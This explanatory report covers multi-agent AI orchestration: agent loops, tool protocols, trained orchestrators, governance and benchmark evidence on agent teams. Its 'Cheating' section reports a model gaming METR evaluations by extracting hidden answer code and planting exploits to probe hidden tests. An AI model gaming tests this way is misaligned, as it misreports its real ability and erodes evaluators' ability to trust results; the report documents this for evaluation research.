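# AI systems that orchestrate tools and other models: what they can do and how they might be governed

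## How a system of models and tools works

An orchestrated AI system is a group of AI models and ordinary computer programs that work on one task under the direction of a lead model or program. The lead divides the task, hands pieces to other models or to software such as a search engine, and combines the results. Businesses use these systems to write software, search documents and prepare reports.

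Each model is usually a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The trained network without any tools, instructions or other models attached is called the base model. A base model can only produce output. Anything else the system does, such as opening a web page or making a payment, depends on other software that reads the output and acts on it.

### The agent loop

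An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It outputs an action, receives the result and outputs another action, until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

Suppose a user asks an agent how many otters live in Scotland. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and permissions, first assembles the context, which is the text that the model will receive. It contains the standing instructions, the question and a list of tools with a short description of each. The model's first output is probably a tool call, a short, structured request to run outside software. A sample in the July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for tool calls, names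 a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, "otters". The scaffold recognises the request, checks that the model has permission to make it (some scaffolds pause here to ask a person) and runs the search. It adds the results to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The next output might be a call to open one of the pages, and the one after that might be an answer, which ends the loop.

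Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extra tools and memory. Other writers often treat the two words as synonyms, and "scaffold" in the broad sense covers the software, tools and memory.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ)
oₜ = E(aₜ)
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

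Here h is the agent's history so far, π is the decision function (in practice, the model), a is the action, E is the environment of websites, files and programs, and o is the result. The third line appends the action and its result to the history. Each later step therefore depends on everything before it, until the history becomes too long for the model and the scaffold has to cut some of it.

### One report, four agents

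Clutter causes problems well before that limit. OpenAI's *Subagents* guide warns that exploration notes, test logs and error messages can bury the user's requirements and make a long session less reliable. The usual remedy is to move part of the work to a subagent, an agent that handles one part of a task, usually with a separate context. An orchestrator, which can be a model or a program, splits the task, starts the subagents, assigns the parts and combines the results.

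Suppose a heating company asks for a report on the European market for home heat pumps. The orchestrator's context holds the request, the name of a sales spreadsheet and a list of tools, one of which starts a subagent. In its first output, the orchestrator calls that tool twice. One call starts a search subagent with this instruction: "List the five largest manufacturers and their main announcements this year. Give the page and date for each. Use at most 400 words." The other starts a data subagent with this instruction: "From the sales file, compute units sold per country for 2023 to 2025 and the yearly growth. Return a table and note any missing months."

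The two subagents run at the same time, each in its own loop. The search subagent may open forty pages, but the orchestrator receives only the 400 words. The data subagent writes and runs a small program, then returns a table and one remark: "Poland has no figures for November 2024." The orchestrator writes a draft from these two replies. It then starts a checking subagent, gives it the draft, the table and the list of pages, and tells it to compare every figure with its source. The checker might reply: "Paragraph 3 gives growth in Italy as 12%. The table has 21%." The orchestrator corrects the figure and sends the report to the user.

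If the search subagent omits that one manufacturer's figure was a forecast, the orchestrator will not have that information, and the checker can recover it only by opening the page again. Kim and colleagues regard this loss as inherent in multi-agent systems, because a single agent keeps one continuous record, while a team has to compress its findings into messages. Dividing the work, writing the messages and merging the replies also take time and computation, which together are the coordination overhead.

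### Five ways to connect agents

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share. C is the communication structure, or who can send text to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops. In the heat-pump example, A has four members, E includes the web and the spreadsheet, and C links each subagent only to the orchestrator.

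Varying C and Ω gives the five arrangements the paper compares. In the table, k is the maximum number of steps per agent, n the number of agents, r the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, and d the number of debate rounds.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges text | How the answer comes about | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody: one agent holds the whole history | The agent's last output | k |
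| Independent | Each agent reports to a collector | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them | nk |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator reviews and combines the work | rnk |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate until they converge | dnk |
| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some direct messages between subagents | The orchestrator combines the work after peer exchange | rnk plus the peer exchanges |

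Three subagents that each take ten steps per round make about sixty model calls over two rounds, while a single agent with the same step limit makes ten. Kim and colleagues evened out the number of calls in their experiments by allowing the single agent more steps, and they found that the best arrangement depended heavily on the task.

The single arrangement includes even an agent that uses a dozen tools and criticises its own drafts, because that agent still makes every decision in one loop. In the independent arrangement, Kim and colleagues removed all comparison of answers to isolate the effect of running agents side by side. Most real uses of parallel agents do more than this, such as having a model pick the best of several answers.

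Commercial systems do not always fit within one row. In the agent teams that Anthropic offers in its coding product Claude Code, a lead assigns tasks and combines results, but teammates also message each other directly, so the arrangement is a hybrid. The set of agents can also change during a run. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests orchestrators that create subagents as they go and give each one a role, a base model, a set of tools and a context, so nobody can list all the parts of such a system before it starts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for its Kimi K2.5 system, then up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6.

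### The two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between agents and tools, so developers don't have to write a new one for every pairing. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) page describes a system made up of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model and keeps the conversation. Each server offers tools or data and communicates with the host through its own client, which runs inside the host. A server receives only the information a request needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host manages permissions and user consent.

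As of the July 2026 version of MCP, every request is self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header. A gateway between a company's agents and their tools can therefore block a particular tool without parsing the rest of the request. If a tool needs confirmation partway through, the server returns a reply marked "input required" and the client repeats the request with the answer attached. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated build systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is better evidence of how many developers build on MCP than of how often agents use it.

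Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* page recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four objects the protocol standardises: an agent card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task; a message; and an artifact, which is whatever the task produces.

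If the heating company's orchestrator needs sales data from a market research firm that runs its own agent, it fetches the firm's card from a fixed web address, sends a message and receives a task number. It can then follow the task through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and collect the finished table. It is not told which base model the other agent runs, which tools that agent called or whether a third agent did the work. A2A is designed this way because firms will not open their internal systems to each other. The orchestrator and its three subagents form an agent team, meaning several agents that work on a shared task under one owner. When the research firm's agent joins, they become part of an agent network, whose members have different owners and no common controller.

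### Copies of one model, or a mix

All four agents in the heat-pump example could be runs of the same base model. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental feature of OpenAI's programming interface in which subagents share the model and tools of the request that starts them. Copies differ only in their instructions and context. This keeps the system simple, but a checker that is a copy of the writer may well miss the writer's errors.

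A mixed system can send each piece of work to the model that handles it best or most cheaply. *Sakana Fugu*, which the Japanese company Sakana AI launched in 2026, is a language model trained to call a pool of other companies' models. Customers send a request to one address and get one answer, as if they had called a single model.

Off-the-shelf models are poor at this kind of choice. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) asked several of them to direct a mixed pool. GPT-5 sent most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5. Several groups have responded by training small models specifically to direct larger ones.

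### How a small model learns to direct larger ones

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to direct a pool of models that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the basic version, the Conductor leaves the solving to these models, called workers. It reads a question and writes three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain English, the number of the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers that each worker may see. A program then runs the steps in order, five at most, and returns the last worker's output as the answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor told worker 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and worker 0 to implement it in Python. The third list let worker 0 see all earlier answers and worker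 2 see none.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a rule scores them and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the better ones. The scoring rule is simple. A response whose lists the program cannot read earns 0, a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer earns 0.5, and a plan that leads to the right answer earns 1. For each question the model writes a group of plans, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

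A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their values of A are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The algorithm makes plans like the first two more likely and plans like the last two less likely. Training took only 960 problems and 200 rounds of this. Late in training, the Conductor was assigning planners and instructing workers to verify each other's answers, even though the rule doesn't reward planning or checking as such.

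Training the orchestrator does not change the workers. *E³-Orch* (2026) also keeps the workers fixed and treats them as part of the orchestrator's environment. A developer can therefore train an orchestrator to use models that belong to someone else, as long as the developer can send those models requests.

The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, a modest gain over the 74.8% scored by GPT-5, the best single worker. Su and colleagues provide a more revealing comparison by reporting results for the same small model, Qwen3-8B, at several stages. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, it scored 4.7% with search and a code interpreter, 30.6% when it could also call larger models, and 37.1% after training as an orchestrator. Most of the rise came from access to the larger models. Training had a greater effect on cost than on accuracy, cutting the average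 cost per question, over this test and a second one, from 27.6 to 9.2 US cents. The cost fell because training gave no reward for wrong answers and a larger reward for correct ones that were cheap, fast and in line with the user's stated preferences about tools.

Spreading calls more evenly across the pool of workers is weaker evidence of skill. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that at first sent most calls to one of three workers, but after training split them 34.2, 33.1 and 32.6 percent. The paper presents this as systematic load balancing, but choosing at random would produce much the same split.

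### From prototypes to products

Su and colleagues count Toolformer and ToolLLM, both from 2023, among the early work on tool use. Both projects trained models on examples of tool calls. Prototypes with several agents appeared the same year. *SwarmAgentic* (2025) cites AutoAgents, which generated agents automatically, and AgentVerse, which had them collaborate. At first, developers built most of the coordination by hand, in prompts and code. A2A followed in April 2025, and the trained orchestrators described above appeared at the end of that year. In March 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) listed seven coding products with subagents, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. OpenAI now turns subagents on by default in Codex. Anthropic says the main agent in Claude Code hands a task to a subagent whenever the task matches that subagent's description.

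### Model-level governance

Model-level governance means rules and safety practices based on an individual model's capabilities. A company or regulator tests the model, judges what it could do if misused or out of control, and applies safeguards or restrictions to it. For example, the export controls that Sakana AI mentions in its launch announcement apply specifically to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

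It made sense to begin with the base model. It has a single provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, which can test it before anyone else has access. A deployer, the organisation that uses a model or system under its own authority, may add any combination of tools, instructions and partner models, and no tester could try them all. The model also determines much of what a system can do. Reid and colleagues point out that a harness and scaffold are not enough to make a competent agent, and that today's agents get much of their skill from training at the companies that make the models.

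Sakana AI advertises Fugu Ultra, the stronger version of its product, as matching Fable 5 and Mythos Preview and offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The performance claim rests on the company's own comparison. Neither of those two models is in Fugu's pool, and the sales argument depends on the fact that a restriction on named models does not cover a system built from other models.

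## What tests of tool-using agents measure

Developers usually back their claims about agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For agents, the tester also has to provide a place to work, such as a folder of code or a virtual computer, along with tools and a limit on time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

In late 2026, the best public agents succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They complete most short, routine tasks on a desktop computer. They do much worse on long tasks that require several applications and on the hardest professional work.

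### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% on an easy benchmark may indicate less ability than 20% on a hard one. Time horizons address this problem by using the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a methods page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the calculation.

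METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its test tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs an agent on each task six times. Software scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

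Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to this decline. In symbols:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a sixteen-hour task.

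Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for four hours. Its chance of success on a particular four-hour task may also be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

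The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. Each task is also a single piece of work that is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, so a team of agents would not score higher on this scale by solving them in parallel.

Test results are less exact than they look. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

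That interval treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the trend. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the tasks would look harder.

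Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### The November 2026 results

By May 2026 that set of tasks was too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses new, harder tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that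 the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the 27-hour figure is somewhat uncertain.

METR also uses tests that don't produce a time horizon, such as the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of Mythos 5.2's performance on this test. METR also based the rating on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text.

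Results differ on tasks where a program cannot check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a trial in which METR had models design new AI evaluations and its own researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design can be respectable without being one that METR would adopt.

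Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a similar set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

One explanation for the gap is how the models are trained. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a program can score each attempt immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. There is still little evidence on judgment, since METR has only a few tasks that test it. Faisal reports that METR researcher Matt Putz called these tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

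### Computer use and professional work

Many office tasks involve clicking through ordinary programs rather than writing code. OSWorld tests this with 361 tasks on a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and a script checks whether the agent completed each one. Intelligence-Indeed Agent ranked first on 7 August 2026 with a score of 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official rankings. When scores are that high, the test does little to distinguish one strong agent from another. Epoch AI, a research group, interprets a near-perfect score as the ability to carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux, which is much less than an office job requires.

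OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks span desktop and web applications from several professions, and they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint. The benchmark's own leaderboard also gives partial credit. An agent that fills in nine fields of a form correctly and one wrongly would get most of the partial credit, but the task would not count as completed.

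When the developers published *OSWorld2.0* in June 2026, GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. That result predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is probably not the current limit. The types of failure may persist after scores improve. *OSWorld2.0* found that agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped checks. They seldom had trouble with the controls or the coding.

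*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark on 2 November for highly paid professional work in finance, law, chip design, biology and seven other fields. The best model scored 12%. The benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance because its designers wanted the fields where they expect AI companies to earn most of their early revenue. They also meant it to be hard for the best models available, so an agent that scores 12% might do far better on routine bookkeeping or a standard contract.

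### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data on tasks that its staff gave to agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the business that runs trained models.

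The gap between agents' performance on tests and at work looks larger when they are required to succeed more often. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. In company data, the length was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for matching models were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

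Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the longer figures from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, without running METR's tasks. The human times may not be comparable either. An experienced employee would finish a task faster than METR's newcomers, so a company that uses the employee's time will report a shorter horizon for the same agent. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. It is hard to tell how much of the gap would remain after correcting for these problems.

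Test tasks are tidier than jobs. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas an employee relies on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project. For example, an agent asked by a manager to "clean up the customer list" has to find out whether that means deleting duplicates, correcting addresses or removing people who have left. It may also need access to another department's database, and someone there may have to approve the change.

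Mistakes also do more harm at work than in tests, where the tester can wipe the virtual computer after each run. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that stops halfway and an agent that deletes the whole customer list both get zero, though only the second would do lasting damage at work.

### Reliability

Few businesses would accept a payroll system that worked half the time, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. With the formula above and β at 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 6 hours and 45 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. These figures are illustrative, because the real slope varies between models and the formula is least reliable at the extremes.

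METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

How reliable a business needs an agent to be depends on how much work it takes to check its output. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code in a minute and throw the code away if it fails, so an agent that succeeds half the time can still save hours. If the only way to check a legal memo is to redo the research, an agent with the same success rate is of very little use.

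### Cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

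How such runs were scored affected the result more than anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 article on the technology news site eWEEK. The higher figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks could measure. The lower figure is a safer measure of work done without cheating, but it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. METR thinks the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

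### Scaffolds and spending limits

A score therefore measures a whole system, which includes the model and its particular scaffold, tools and budget. METR saw this when it moved its tests from one software platform to another. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both models had significantly higher success rates on the old platform, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. Other models showed no significant difference, and the gap for o3 disappeared when METR compared the platforms on its newer set of tasks.

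In the OSWorld-Verified rankings, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on its own, about four points below the leading agent system. Tools and partner models can matter far more: Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam jumped once it could call larger models. Yutori's table records the maximum number of steps, whether the agent could write code or read a text description of the screen, and whether it made several attempts. Scores are not fully comparable between entries that differ in these columns.

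Extra attempts can raise a score without any improvement in the model if something can pick out the successful one. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest a smaller gain. With a third of tasks always solved, a third never solved and a third solved half the time, three attempts would raise the success rate from 50% to 62.5%.

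Long runs are also expensive, because the model rereads its whole history at every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps, which costs about $81, and about 40 million over 200 steps, which costs about $322. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost, though discounts for repeated text can lower it. A tester on a tight budget may cut off a run that was about to succeed, which is why METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

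## When a team of agents beats a single agent

A team of agents usually does more computation than a single agent and often has different instructions and tools, so a higher score does not prove that the teamwork helped. Researchers can isolate the effect of teamwork by keeping the model, tools and computation the same and changing only how the agents are organised. In such comparisons, teams do much better than single agents on work that splits into independent parts, and much worse when each step depends on the one before. Teams with larger budgets sometimes score higher, but a single agent with a better base model can sometimes match them for less money.

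### One budget, five arrangements

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one of their five arrangements and one benchmark, and kept the prompts, tools and total number of steps the same. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the same tasks. For example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is a gain of 80.8%.

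| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
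| Terminal-Bench | Technical work by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The financial questions split easily into separate tasks. In a centralised team, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and covered less material.

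PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though every agent could already see it. Only the third agent did any crafting, and the team's messages used computation that the task needed.

Teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average across all benchmarks and arrangements. Large gains and large losses cancel out in that average, so it cannot be used to predict whether a team will do better on a particular task.

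Coordination overhead explains much of the loss. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With about 4,800 tokens per task in each case, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens for each turn and the centralised team 170. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T taken by a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. The paper concludes that, on a fixed budget, agents have too little left for their own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Its results for larger teams are less clear-cut, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models, did best with seven agents.

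A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny by the standards of late 2026, when agents work for hours on one task. The models are also old, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The direction of the largest effects is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

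### Choosing an arrangement in advance

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. One part of it describes how the value of extra agents depends on P, the single agent's success rate:

effect of adding agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the equation predicts that extra agents reduce performance. The proposed reason is that a strong single agent leaves few errors for a team to correct, while the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

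This threshold fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software tests. It fits Workbench less well, where decentralised teams gained 5.6% even though the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call this saturation effect their most robust finding. The threshold depends on the term that combines the single agent's success rate with team size, which was only suggestive under their two stricter checks. The term that passed both checks is the single agent's success rate on its own, and its positive coefficient means only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

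The full equation has an R² of 0.373 on configurations that the researchers held back from the fitting. R² compares the equation's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect equation and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. This equation's R² of 0.373 means its squared errors are still 63% as large as those from guessing the average. Yet it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

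Both figures can be true because picking the best arrangement only requires ranking the arrangements correctly. If the equation predicts 30% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the true rates are 45% and 65%, both predictions are much too low, but they still correctly rank the team first.

The 87% applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues had much more trouble predicting success rates on a benchmark they had left out of the fitting. A simpler equation that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little to the predictions. A developer with an unfamiliar kind of task would probably learn more from a small trial of a single agent and a team than from these predictions.

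### Unchecked errors

Suppose three agents each have a 10% chance of getting a figure wrong, and a collector puts all three figures into a report. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An orchestrator that caught three quarters of the errors would reduce that chance to about 7%.

Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of their runs. They estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where an orchestrator checks the work. These figures are estimates, based on the text that the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not counts of wrong answers, because single agents failed at 53.4% of the tasks and a 17-fold rise in failures would be impossible. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the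 error-growth figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

The paper measures the value of checking more directly. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams whose agents reviewed each other's work or reported to an orchestrator, and rose by 4.6% in teams whose agents worked independently.

### How much faster a team can be

Teams can also save time, within a limit that engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one agent an hour, and the agent could share out a fraction p of the work. The remaining 1 − p has to happen in sequence and takes equally long however many agents there are. With s agents, the shared part takes p/s of an hour, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup S is the original hour divided by that time:

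S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a one-hour job can be divided, five agents need 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 of an hour, which is 3.6 times as fast as one agent. If 50% can be divided, they are at most 1.7 times as fast, and at 20% only 1.2 times. Even an unlimited number of agents could not exceed 10, 2 and 1.25 times the speed of one agent in these three cases. These figures come from Amdahl's law and assume that communication takes no time, so real teams should do worse.

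*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of one to five copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, such as parts of a library of mathematical functions. In the most divisible version, 18 of the 20 were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most sequential version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance.

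As the law predicts, teams gained most on divisible work, where they were typically about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. That was significantly below the limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it. On the most sequential work, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Assigned and self-organised work

In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks and message each other about them. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests during the work rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. They also replaced files teammates had written earlier, and started on functions that depended on code not yet written.

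Communication is part of the problem. If every agent in a team of n can message every other agent, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 for five agents and 45 for ten. If one agent leads and the others communicate only with it, there are 4 pairs for five agents and 9 for ten. The self-organised teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens but finished nothing.

Self-organised teams had one advantage, which was that a slow agent delayed them less because the others could take over its unfinished work. In each round, the slowest agent finished a median of 2.64 seconds behind the average in teams with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds behind in self-organised ones. This did little to make up for the extra conflicts and failed tests.

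The experiment probably makes central control look better than it is. The researchers had divided the work themselves and knew which subtasks depended on which. A real orchestrator has to use tokens to work this out and may get it wrong.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, decentralised teams succeeded slightly more often on average (47.7%) than single agents (46.6%) or centralised teams (46.3%), probably because their agents debated answers. Agents can compare evidence without interfering with each other, but agents that edit the same files can destroy each other's work.

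### The cost of building a whole application

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares newer models under conditions closer to commercial use, with no common budget. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, first as a single agent and then as a team with up to five subagents at once. Both models ran at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model produces to work through a problem. Other agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and each application's score is the share of tests it passed.

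| Model and effort | Score, single → team | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

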